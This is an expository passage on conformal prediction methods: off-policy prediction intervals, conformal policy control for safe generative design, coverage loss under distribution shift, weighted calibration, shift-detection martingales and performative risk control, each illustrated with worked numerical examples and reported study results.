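COPP's intervals start from the outcomes expected under the behaviour policy and move both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount. This makes them wider than necessary if the target policy's results are much better or worse. Suppose total rewards mostly lie between 90 and 110 under the behaviour policy and between 130 and 150 under the target policy. An interval centred on 100 has to run from 50 to 150 to cover the target policy's rewards.

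Foffano and colleagues calibrate each end of the interval separately, with a miss rate of α/2 for each, so the total probability of a miss is still at most α. In the example, both ends move up by 40, and the interval runs from 130 to 150. A second version of the method leaves out the expected outcomes and uses weighted quantiles of the recorded totals.

They tested these methods on a simulated shop that could stock up to ten items and had to decide how many to order each day without knowing the demand. The behaviour policy followed a near-optimal rule but ordered at random 40% of the time. The target policies ordered at random 15% to 65% of the time. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over 30 runs.

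With 20 steps, COPP's symmetric intervals kept their coverage for every target policy, but they grew much longer as the policies diverged. Calibrating the ends separately gave shorter intervals and better coverage. The baseline estimated quantiles by importance sampling, with no conformal guarantee. Its intervals were about as good when the policies were similar, but too short and off-centre when the policies differed. With 40 steps, the baseline reached 90% coverage only when the policies were almost the same. All the conformal methods had higher coverage than the baseline, though Foffano and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to compare them with a conformal version of it.

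The theoretical limit on the error from estimated weights grows with the largest possible ratio of a run. For the target policy that chose at random 65% of the time, a run of 20 steps could have a ratio of about 16,000, which makes the limit far too large to guarantee anything. The evidence that the method works is therefore the measured coverage.

### Replacing the end of a run with a prediction

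Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, avoid multiplying ratios over a whole run in tasks that never end and where later rewards count for less. Their method adds up the rewards observed over k steps and samples the value of everything after that from a learned model. It calibrates on these partly predicted totals, using randomly selected fragments of different runs. Fragments more typical of the target policy are more likely to be selected.

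A larger k uses more real rewards and relies less on the model, but it needs longer records and brings back some of the difficulty of long runs. Gan and colleagues report much better coverage than the model alone achieved, both in synthetic problems and in the MountainCar task. But their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and, unlike that of ordinary conformal prediction, it weakens if the model's predictions are biased.

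### One outcome or the average

All these intervals are for a single outcome, such as the relevance of one recommendation or the total reward of one run. Off-policy evaluation has traditionally estimated a policy's average outcome, called its value. An interval for the value can be much narrower. If a policy's outcomes are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a 90% prediction interval for one outcome runs from about 34 to 66, however much data one has. A 90% confidence interval for the mean, based on 10,000 outcomes under that policy, runs from about 49.8 to 50.2.

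Confusing an interval for the average outcome with a prediction interval for individual outcomes causes errors. Zhang and colleagues adapted two standard methods for estimating average outcomes, and the resulting intervals contained far fewer than 90% of individual outcomes. A prediction interval, in turn, may not contain the average. Suppose a policy gives a reward of 10 in 95% of cases and −1,000 in the other 5%. An interval that includes only the value 10 contains 95% of outcomes, but the average reward is −40.5.

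Papers don't always distinguish a policy's expected total reward from the total reward of a single run. Foffano and colleagues define a policy's value as its expected total reward and describe their intervals as predictions of that value. But they calibrate on the totals of single runs, so their guarantee applies to the total of a new run.

### Ranking policies by their lower endpoints

A cautious designer might compute a prediction interval for the reward under each candidate policy and choose the policy with the highest lower endpoint. For a single policy fixed in advance, a lower endpoint of 60 with α = 0.1 means the next reward will be at least 60 with probability 90% or more, averaged over users and calibration samples. This rule suits someone who wants the highest reward they can be nearly certain of getting, which is also the purpose of the worst-case-in-set rule for treatments.

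The lower endpoint doesn't show which policy is better on average or which is safest in the worst cases. The following policies have known reward distributions, and each lower endpoint is the highest value that the reward meets or exceeds with at least 90% probability.

| Policy | Rewards | Lower endpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 in 95% of cases, −1,000 in 5% | 60 | 7 |
| B | always 50 | 50 | 50 |
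| C | 100 in 80% of cases, 40 in 20% | 40 | 88 |

Ranking these policies by the lower endpoint gives the opposite order to ranking them by the average. It also puts policy A first, even though A is the only one that can have a disastrous result, because that result is rare enough to fall outside the interval. With a smaller α of 0.01, the interval includes that result, and A's lower endpoint is −1,000.

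With real records, the endpoints also depend on the amount of evidence. A target policy that differs greatly from the behaviour policy has a small effective sample size, so its interval may be very long or infinite and its rank low. This caution is reasonable because the designer knows little about such a policy. But a low rank caused by limited evidence is not evidence that the policy is bad, and a small trial that collected more relevant records could change the rank.

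Choosing between policies also weakens the guarantee. The highest of several lower endpoints is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. If a designer compares ten policies, each with a miss rate of at most α, the chosen policy's interval can miss with probability up to 10α. Setting α = 0.01 for each policy would limit this probability to 10% but make the intervals longer. This correction works only for a short list of policies fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard weighted conformal prediction requires a new distribution that doesn't depend on the calibration data. A policy tuned on the same records therefore needs a different method (see "Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one").

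## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

A laboratory may have an old generative model that is safe, in that cells can usually make the proteins it designs, but that may never find anything much better. It may also have a newer model, trained to propose more effective proteins, but nobody has tried it, and cells might be unable to make most of its designs. *Conformal Policy Control*, the paper by Prinster and colleagues that also dealt with false claims in medical answers, describes how to move from an old policy towards a new one as far as a chosen risk level allows.

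### Why choosing a policy spoils the estimates

With the weights from the last section, the laboratory could use its old records to estimate how often each candidate policy would propose an unusable protein. It could then deploy the most ambitious candidate whose estimate was acceptable. Prinster and colleagues point out that this choice favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 20 candidates all fail 15% of the time, and that the laboratory has an independent estimate for each, based on 100 proteins. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of them will typically be around 8%.

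Prediction intervals have the same problem as the lower endpoints in the last section. Once the laboratory uses its intervals to choose a policy, the distribution of the next case depends on the calibration data, so coverage can fall below the target. Dividing α among the candidate policies helps only when there are few of them, and training a generative model amounts to searching an enormous number.

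### When earlier data determine later inputs

Fannjiang and colleagues formalized a closely related problem in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022). A laboratory measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses the model to choose the next proteins. Different measurements would have led the laboratory to choose different proteins. The relation between a protein and its properties stays the same, as in ordinary covariate shift, but the new inputs now depend on the earlier data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and note that it also describes active learning, in which a model selects the examples it will learn from next.

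Weighted conformal prediction in its usual form can't handle this dependence. Its proof uses the probability that the data would have if the new example had swapped places with a calibration example. With feedback, that swap would also have changed the model and therefore the distribution of the new example. Fannjiang and colleagues include this change in the weights. For each example that could have been the new one, they calculate how probable it would have been under a policy based on all the others. This gives valid prediction sets for any regression model, but only for a single round of design.

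Bayesian optimisation picks each new experiment using a model of the results so far. According to Prinster and colleagues, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson restricted this search to regions where the prediction sets were narrow enough in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023). This made the problem circular, because the sets depended on how the policy would distribute its choices and the policy depended on the sets. Stanton's team also noted that the existing theory didn't cover several rounds of feedback.

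*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and two others, 2024) extended the theory to many rounds. Its guarantees still apply only to the outcomes of a given policy. If a designer uses the resulting sets to select a policy, that choice depends on the data in a further way that the weights do not account for.

### Capping the new policy

Conformal policy control directly calibrates the choice of policy from a single range that runs from the safe policy to the new one. The control parameter, β, caps how much more probable the new policy may make an action than the safe policy does, so a larger β allows a more aggressive policy. The method has five steps.

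1. Run the safe policy and record each action and its loss. Use some of the records to train the new policy, by any method, and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For a given β, give each action its probability under the new policy, or β times its probability under the safe policy if that is smaller. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Weight each calibration record by the probability of its action under this capped policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
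4. Compute the weighted average loss, including an imaginary extra record that has the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B. This average is the adjusted risk.
5. Start with a β so small that the capped policy equals the safe one. Raise β until the adjusted risk would exceed α, and use the last value before that.

The loss of an action does not depend on β. A protein that cells can't make is unusable whichever policy proposed it, and β changes only how often the laboratory proposes it. Computing the weights doesn't require a model of the outcomes, because they depend only on the probabilities that the policies give to actions.

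The laboratory doesn't have to train a new model for each β. It can draw proposals from the new policy and keep each with a probability equal to the smaller of 1 and β × (safe probability)/(new probability). The proposals it keeps follow the capped policy. If β is small, this method would discard most proposals, so it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and discard some of those instead. The same two models can therefore serve users with different values of α, though this takes some extra computation.

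### An example with two actions

Suppose a safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and an ordinary action 90% of the time. A new policy takes the risky action 80% of the time because that action usually brings a higher reward. The risky action violates a constraint in 30% of cases, and the ordinary action never does. If each violation has a loss of 1, the safe policy has a risk of 0.03 and the new one has a risk of 0.24.

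| β | Risky action, capped | Ordinary action, capped | Probability of risky action after rescaling | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.24 |

With a cap of β = 1, the capped probabilities add up to only 0.3, so rescaling them raises the probability of the risky action from 10% to 33%. A designer who set β = 1 by hand, expecting to get the safe policy back, would more than triple the risk.

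The designer doesn't know the 30% violation rate and has to rely on records. Suppose the safe policy produced 100 calibration records. Ten include the risky action, and three of those ten include a violation. At β = 1, each risky record has weight 3.33 and each ordinary record has weight 0.74. The weighted average loss is 0.10, but the imaginary extra record raises the adjusted risk to 0.129. With α = 0.1, the method therefore stops earlier, at β = 0.69, where the true risk is 0.077. With 1,000 records in the same proportions, it stops at β = 0.96, where the true risk is 0.097.

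Capping also makes the estimates more reliable. Without a cap, each risky record would have a weight of 8, and the effective sample size of the 100 records would be only about 16. At β = 1, it is about 62.

### Stopping at the first excess

The risk doesn't always rise with β. Like generalised conformal risk control, the method stops searching at the first β where the adjusted risk is too high.

This rule can reject a safe new policy. Suppose a safe policy takes a familiar action 90% of the time, action A 9% of the time and action B 1% of the time. A new policy takes them 5%, 15% and 80% of the time. Action A violates the constraint half the time and the other two never do, so the new policy's risk is 0.075. But raising β increases A before it increases B, because the safe policy rarely takes B. At β = 1, the capped policy takes A 60% of the time and has a risk of 0.30. With α = 0.1 and unlimited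 data, the method stops at β = 0.14. The resulting policy takes A 20% of the time and B 2% of the time, so it is riskier than the new policy and probably less useful.

### The guarantee

If the safe policy's risk is at most α and losses lie between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action satisfies

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any one record. Suppose we compute the cap, replace one record and compute it again. The difference between the two caps, divided by the smaller one, is at most ε on average. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.145.

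In the two-action example, replacing a violation with an ordinary record raises the cap from 0.69 to 1.01 (47%) if there are 100 records, but by only about 5% if there are 1,000. Most replacements change the cap much less because few records are violations.

The proof works like the one for generalised conformal risk control, but with weighted averages. The chosen cap again depends on which case is the new one, and the ε term accounts for this. The factor max(α, B − α) is the largest possible difference between a single loss and α.

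The corresponding guarantee for medical answers required losses to change smoothly with the control parameter, but they jump when a claim drops out. Conformal policy control requires only that the policy change smoothly, which capping ensures. Raising β by 5% raises or lowers the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1.05. The designer therefore doesn't need to assume anything about how losses vary between similar actions.

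The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, as in conformal risk control. In the two-action example, about 5% of 100-record calibration samples contain no violations. For those samples, the method allows all or most of the new policy, and the true risk is usually above 0.2. Across all samples, the average risk is about 0.09, within the target of 0.1.

### Choosing which examples to learn from

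Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on active learning with three existing datasets. One has 8,192 records of a simulated robot arm, another is the set of aircraft noise measurements that Tibshirani and colleagues used, and the third has 33,005 records from a survey of medical care in the United States. The task was to choose further examples that would make a regression model as accurate as possible. The new policy favoured the examples the model was most uncertain about.

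The datasets contain no safety constraints, so Prinster and colleagues created one. The more an example departed from the main pattern in the data, the more likely it was to count as infeasible. About half the examples were infeasible. An uncertain model tends to pick unusual examples, while the safe policy favoured typical ones. Each run began with 48 examples, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. The target was α = 0.2.

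The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target on all three datasets while the model's error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control, because infeasible examples had noisier labels and avoiding them gave the model better data.

Very small calibration samples leave little room to depart from the safe policy. With ten records and α = 0.2, two violations raise the adjusted risk of the safe policy itself to 3/11, or 0.27, which is above α, so the method does not move towards the new policy at all.

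### Designing sequences

The test closest to protein design used an Ehrlich function, an artificial problem that imitates the search for better biological molecules. The aim was to find a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contained four hidden patterns of four symbols each. Sequences containing certain pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce.

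To obtain a safe policy, Prinster and colleagues started from one feasible sequence and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates sequences and keeps the best. This gave them about 100,000 scored sequences. They then trained a small, 14-million-parameter language model on pairs in which the second sequence was similar to the first but scored higher.

They improved the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They chose this technique as a demanding test because earlier work had found that it often produces infeasible sequences. In each round, they capped the improved model before drawing new sequences from it.

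Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With control, the chosen α limited this share, and the sequences still improved from round to round. At values of α above 0.6, the controlled models did slightly better than the uncontrolled one. Prinster and colleagues suggest that this is because the controlled models wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

A limit above 0.6 allows more than half of all proposals to fail. This may suit a laboratory in which a failed design wastes only time and materials. If a violation could injure a patient, α would have to be far lower, and the improvement at 0.6 is no evidence that control would raise performance at that lower limit.

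The guarantee also applies to each action separately, not to a whole project. At α = 0.2, a run of ten actions could have two violations on average. Prinster and colleagues motivate their work with systems that must go offline after causing harm. The designer of such a system would have to account for the total number of actions when choosing α.

### Penalties tuned by hand

The usual way to keep a new policy close to a safe one is to penalise or limit the difference between them during training. Reinforcement learning often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This is justified in theory because the risk of the new policy is at most that of the safe policy plus a term that grows with the divergence. But the weight of the penalty doesn't translate directly into a level of harm. To find the weight that gives a violation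 rate of 10%, a designer would ordinarily have to train policies with several weights and deploy each one, including some unsafe ones, to measure its violation rate.

A fixed cap limits risk without calibration. If the final policy takes each action at most c times as often as the safe policy does, its risk is at most c times as high. In the two-action example, β = 1 gives c = 3.33 and a limit of 3.33 × 0.03 = 0.10, which equals the true risk because every violation comes from the risky action. Calibration helps when violations come from other actions. If the three violations among the 100 records had all followed the ordinary action, the new policy would probably be safer than the old one, and the method would leave it unchanged.

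Prinster and colleagues compared their method with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which uses one model to predict the reward of each option and another to predict whether it is feasible. They tested both on a two-dimensional function with an unknown feasible region. The safe policy was a bell-shaped distribution that lay mostly inside this region but away from the best point. They ran constrained Bayesian optimisation at temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the options that look best.

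With α = 0.4, the baseline exceeded the target violation rate at all three temperatures. Adding conformal policy control brought the rate well below 0.4, with similar or better rewards. Lower temperatures seemed to reduce the baseline's violations slightly in early rounds, but users cannot determine from the method which temperature, if any, would give a rate of 0.4.

This comparison supports the claim that a hand-tuned setting may not achieve a chosen risk level. It does not test a divergence penalty, because temperature doesn't directly limit how far the policy moves from the safe one. A well-tuned penalty might have achieved the same violation rate and reward, and the comparison doesn't measure how many trials tuning it would take.

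Seldonian algorithms also let the user state an acceptable risk directly. They return a policy only if the data show with high probability that it keeps risk within that limit. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average, but a policy that fails the test can't be used at all. Conformal policy control can still use such a policy in part, by capping how far it departs from the safe one.

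Prinster and colleagues presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ran all the tests described here themselves, using existing datasets or artificial problems, so the results don't show how the method performs in a working laboratory.

### What the designer must already have

The method requires a policy whose risk is already at most α. Prinster and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because any earlier system with an acceptable risk will do, and a user who knows little can choose a larger α. But if the policy's risk is actually above α, the method can't correct for it, because it falls back on that same policy when the calibration records contain too many violations. A designer can check the assumption against the records. For example, three violations in 100 independent trials show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 7.6%,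 which is enough for α = 0.1 but not for α = 0.05.

Controlling rare harms requires many more records. Suppose α = 0.001 and the designer wants a policy that takes some action 3.33 times as often as the safe policy. The method then needs about 3,300 records, even if none of them shows any harm, because with fewer, the imaginary extra record alone would push the adjusted risk above α.

The safe policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. An action that the safe policy never takes keeps a probability of zero under any cap, so the method can't produce entirely new kinds of action. Actions that are very improbable under the safe policy can be almost as hard to reach. If a new language model makes each of 32 symbols in a sequence twice as probable, the sequence becomes about 4 billion times as probable. The capped policy would then propose it far less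 often than the new model would, unless β were very large.

The designer must be able to compute both policies' probabilities. This is possible with an ordinary language model, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. If a system does not supply these probabilities, the designer would have to estimate the ratios, and errors in the estimates would weaken the guarantee, as they do in off-policy evaluation. The situations in which the policy acts and the consequences of each action must also stay the same (see "What happens to the guarantees when the data change").

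Even when all this holds, the theorem doesn't strictly cover the multi-round experiments. It assumes exact weights, and computing them requires adding up the probabilities of the data in every possible order, of which there are about 1.3 trillion for 15 records. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposals. The sample may miss the most extreme proposals, which would make the adjusted risk too low.

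The mixture causes no error in the first round if all the records are independent draws from the safe policy. In later rounds, each policy depends on earlier results, so treating the records as independent ignores feedback that the exact weights account for. The case for using the method over many rounds therefore depends on the violation rates that Prinster and colleagues measured, for up to 20 rounds in the sequence test.

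## What happens to the guarantees when the data change

Most of the methods described so far need calibration data that represent the cases seen in use, at least after weighting. If a hospital replaces its scanner, its calibration data may no longer represent new cases. The hospital may not notice, because the true diagnoses that would reveal the errors often arrive late or never.

### Sketches of familiar objects

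In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) measured how much coverage remains after such a change. They tested vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They calibrated on 25,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, with α = 0.1, and then used the same threshold on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches of each class.

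Overall coverage was about 86% for all three families of models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), a little below the target. But in every family, the worst class had zero coverage, and 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%. Chance can't explain this, because in simulations where every class had a true coverage of 90%, even the lowest of the 1,000 classes rarely fell below 70%.

The overall figure looked acceptable because the sets contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the model's first choice was right. They contained it only 65–75% of the time when the first choice was wrong, and in the worst classes the first choice was wrong for most sketches.

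Sharma and Dutta found that a class's results on photographs barely predicted its coverage on sketches. They checked coverage, accuracy, confidence and true-label probability, and none had a correlation above 0.19. Accuracy on sketches had a correlation of about 0.7, but measuring it requires labelled sketches. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. The most accurate one identified 73% of the sketches correctly, but 11% of its classes still had coverage below 70%.

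The following results are for CLIP. Conf-OT is a method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores.

| Calibration | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| Threshold per class, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Conf-OT | 90% | 0% | 28 |
| Threshold per class, from labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39 |

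Only labelled sketches helped the worst class. Its 75% coverage may be about the highest measurable, because with 50 test images per class, chance alone would put the lowest of 1,000 classes at about 74%. But this method needs many labels. With 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class had only about 53% coverage.

A system could also pass difficult images to a person. When Sharma and Dutta kept only sketches whose prediction sets had at most five labels, 47–74% of the sketches remained, and measured coverage on them was 88–90%. That coverage is not guaranteed for sketches selected this way.

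Some classes had low coverage even before the shift. On new photographs without the shift, the worst class had only about 20% coverage. On Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, CLIP's sets had 90% coverage overall but 18% for the worst type of car, again without a shift. The shift made coverage more uneven and changed which classes failed. Sharma and Dutta measured only coverage, so their results don't show how much harm the misses would cause.

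### How much harm a shift can add

The possible increase in expected loss depends on δ, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same cases. If 95% of new cases follow the old distribution and 5% are of a kind that never occurred before, δ is 0.05.

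For a fixed setting λ and a loss between 0 and B, the expected loss is the area under the curve of Pr(loss > t) as t runs from 0 to B. The shift changes this probability by at most δ at each t, so it changes the area by at most B·δ. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the same inequality as a lemma. It holds for every λ, including the one chosen by calibration, provided that the new case is independent of the calibration data. If calibration keeps the expected loss at or below α under the old distribution, then under the new one

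expected loss ≤ α + B·δ.

With B = 1, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the risk may reach 0.06, six times the target. A realistic change in the data can bring the risk close to this limit. If 5% of cases are new and all have a loss of 1, while the others still average 0.01, the risk is 0.0595.

Lowering α doesn't solve this problem, because even a setting that never causes a loss on the old distribution could have a risk of 0.05 on the new one. Only a setting that is safe for every possible case, such as marking the whole endoscope image, avoids the extra term. The problem is worse when the stakes are high. With B = 1,000, a shift of just 0.001 can add 1 to the expected loss.

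The extra loss can also fall entirely on one group. A shift of 0.05 could mean the system fails completely for a type of patient that makes up 5% of the total.

A user rarely knows δ. A lower limit is easy to find, since a fall in coverage from 90% to 86% means that δ is at least 0.04. An upper limit requires ruling out a larger difference in the probability of every possible event, including events that involve outcomes nobody has observed yet. Samples of images can't provide an upper limit without further assumptions, because two samples usually have no image in common even if they come from the same distribution. A user with enough labelled new cases to estimate the shift could recalibrate on them instead.

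A shift in the data affects coverage only if it shifts the scores, because the set contains the true outcome exactly when that outcome's score is below the threshold. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* points out that the scores can shift much less than the data. For example, if a clinic's new patients are taller but its blood pressure model ignores height, the patient data may change greatly while the model's errors stay the same.

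This also means a stable distribution of scores isn't fully reassuring. If one class becomes harder to classify and an equally common class becomes easier by the same amount, overall coverage doesn't change, but coverage falls for patients in the class that became harder.

### Giving more weight to similar records

When data drift over time, recent records usually resemble the next case more than old ones do. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* therefore gives each calibration record a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. For example, the latest record could have a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. The next case has a weight of 1, and the threshold is computed as in weighted conformal prediction. Unlike the weights for a known change of policy, these don't require knowing the new distribution.

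Let shareᵢ again be example i's share of the total weight. The guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (sum of shareᵢ · δᵢ),

where δᵢ measures how much it matters which example is the new one. It is the total variation distance between the list of all n + 1 scores and the same list after example i and the new example swap places. If the data are exchangeable, every δᵢ is zero, so the weights do no damage to coverage when nothing has changed.

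The proof adapts the rank argument.

1. Call a score strange if it exceeds the weighted threshold computed from all n + 1 scores. Strange scores never hold more than a share α of the weight. A position drawn at random according to the shares therefore has a strange score with probability at most α.
2. Now swap the new example into the drawn position. If its prediction set misses, its score is strange there too.
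3. Swapping with example i changes the probability of any event by at most δᵢ. The miss rate is therefore at most α plus the weighted average of these distances.

If the data are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per step, multiplying each observation's weight by ρ at every step limits the loss of coverage to 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 2 percentage points. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago and has been stable since, the limit is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99 again, that is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

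A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster but leaves less evidence for calibration. At ρ = 0.9, the calibration weights add up to less than 9, so the new example has more than 10% of the total weight. With α = 0.1, split conformal prediction would then always give an infinite interval.

One test used 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised this to 89.0% but made the intervals 7% wider. Giving recent records more influence on the prediction model as well gave 89.3% coverage, with intervals 7% narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. After the records were shuffled, which makes them exchangeable, all three methods covered 90–91%.

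Weights help less when no record closely resembles the new case. A second test used only data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 American counties. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74% of the results. Weights that favoured counties with similar populations raised this to 82%, or 84% with a weighted model, still short of 90%.

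Farinhas and colleagues extended the method to any monotone loss. They apply the conformal risk control rule to a weighted average of the calibration losses, and the extra term in the guarantee becomes B times the weighted average of the δᵢ. In their main simulation, a model predicted which of ten labels applied to each of 2,000 examples arriving in sequence. The loss was the fraction of true labels missed, and α was 0.2.

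| Data | Average loss, unweighted | Average loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |
| Two sudden changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |

The weighted method met the target on average over the whole sequence in all three settings. But just after a sudden change, nearly all the weight is still on old records, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the loss.

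### Choosing a repair by what is known

Each repair replaces exchangeability with some other piece of knowledge.

| What the user knows | Repair | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The likelihood ratio of each case | Weight cases by the ratio | Coverage of 1 − α in the new population |
| A limit on the size of the shift | Calibrate more strictly | Coverage of 1 − α for every shift within the limit |
| Which records resemble the new case | Fix weights in advance | Coverage of 1 − α minus an unknown gap |
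| The loss after each decision | Adjust λ online | An average over time |
| Labels from the new population | Recalibrate | Coverage of 1 − α in the new population |

Likelihood ratios work well when a policy changes, because software can record the probabilities. They would be little use for the sketches, because photographs and sketches overlap so little that most ratios would be close to zero or enormous.

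*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* describes prediction sets, proposed by Cauchois and colleagues, that are robust to any shift up to a chosen limit, measured by an f-divergence between the old and new distributions. The f-divergences are a family of measures of difference that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For total variation, by the bound above, calibrating at 5% keeps the miss rate at or below 10% under any shift of up to 0.05. But if the target is 1%, a shift of 0.05 is larger than the target itself, so the set has to contain every outcome.

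For rare harms, a limit on the likelihood ratio works better. If no case becomes more than c times as probable, the miss rate rises at most c-fold, as with a capped policy. With c = 2, calibrating at 0.5% keeps the miss rate at or below 1%. The designer must be sure that no new kind of case will appear, because its likelihood ratio would be infinite.

Designers usually set both limits by judgement. A designer who can't quantify the shift could calibrate on data that are probably harder than those met in use. Sharma and Dutta found that thresholds from sketches covered about 93% of ordinary photographs, while thresholds from a second, slightly harder collection of photographs covered only 88–89% of sketches. This approach works only if the designer correctly guesses which data are harder, and protecting single classes still required labelled sketches.

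Correcting with feedback requires the least knowledge about the shift, but the correction comes after harm has already happened. If the new population doesn't resemble the calibration data at all, no method can guarantee coverage for the next case without further assumptions.

### Alarms for a change in the data

A designer who doesn't know whether the data have changed can use a conformal test martingale as an alarm. It turns the rank argument into a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on where each new score will rank among the earlier ones, and the alarm goes off if the gambler reaches 100 units. If the data are exchangeable, all ranks are equally likely and no bet is profitable on average, so the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most 1%.

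One odd case usually isn't enough to trigger the alarm, because the method responds to a sustained run of unusual ranks (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026). The paper uses a threshold of 1,000, which gives a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

Losses can build up before the alarm. Suppose that 5% of incoming cases are of a new kind and score higher than every earlier case. A gambler who bets on high ranks in general, with the best fixed stake, needs about 1,300 cases to reach 100 units. About 65 of those cases are of the new kind, so if each has a loss of 1, they add up to a loss of about 65 before the alarm. Betting only on the top 1% of ranks would shorten the delay to about 80 cases, four of them of the new kind, but the designer would have to know what kind of shift to expect.

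Ranking new scores among all earlier ones also weakens the alarm over time, because scores from after the shift join the comparison and make later ones look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method that avoids this by comparing every score with a fixed reference sample. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, so the method applies a penalty to each bet.

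The penalty can keep the alarm from detecting small shifts. With 1,000 reference scores and the simplest error limit at 99% confidence, a bet on high ranks gains money on average only if the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by more than about 0.05. The shift in the example raises it by 0.025, so the alarm might never go off. Detecting that shift would take more than 4,200 reference scores or a tighter error limit.

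Shifts that come late are harder to detect too. Before the shift, every bet loses money on average because of the penalty, and the gambler has to win it back afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that the typical delay of the earlier method was about nine times longer when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases. They divide the initial money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one of them starts just after the shift and has no losses to win back. In their tests on simulated data and corrupted photographs, this detected shifts two to five times faster when they came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases.

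They also proved that some delay in detecting a shift is unavoidable. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay small, the delay has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift. With their method and a false-alarm probability of 1%, detecting a shift after 4,000 normal cases requires nearly three times as much evidence as detecting one at the start.

Alarms often monitor only the inputs, or a number computed from them such as a classifier's confidence, because labels come too late. Such an alarm can't detect a new disease that produces the same X-rays as a familiar one but needs different treatment. It can also go off after a harmless change. *WATCH* (2025) explains that the standard versions test whether the data are still exchangeable, and a change in image brightness breaks exchangeability even if the model's errors stay the same. The paper proposes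 martingales with weighted ranks, which can test other assumptions.

### Decisions that change the population

Sometimes the system causes the shift. If a bank relaxes its lending rules, people may change how they spend, which alters the data the bank uses to predict defaults. Researchers call such predictions performative. Calibrating λ on old records is then unreliable, because using the new λ changes the population. Selecting a policy also causes a shift, but in that case each action has the same consequences as before.

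In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deal with changes in the data by lowering λ in small steps. In their loan example, a larger λ is more cautious because fewer applicants get credit.

1. Start at a setting that never causes a loss, such as giving no loans.
2. Use the current λ and collect new cases from the population as it now behaves.
3. For each lower λ, add up the average loss that these cases would have at that λ, an allowance for chance, and τ × (current λ − lower λ). The last term allows for the population's reaction.
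4. Move to the lowest λ for which the sum is at most α. Repeat from the second step until the improvement is small.

The number τ must exceed the population's true sensitivity, which is the most the distribution of losses can move when the λ in use changes by one unit. The third term accounts for the shift in distribution, as B·δ does in the bound on added harm, but here the designer controls the size of the shift by choosing the step size.

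Suppose α = 0.1, the allowance for chance is 0.02, τ = 0.5 and the average loss at λ is 0.2 × (1 − λ). Without the third term, the bank would move from λ = 1 straight to 0.6. With it, the bank moves to 0.89, then 0.80, then 0.75, and approaches 0.6. If people react badly to easier credit, the bank sees this in the new cases before it lowers λ further.

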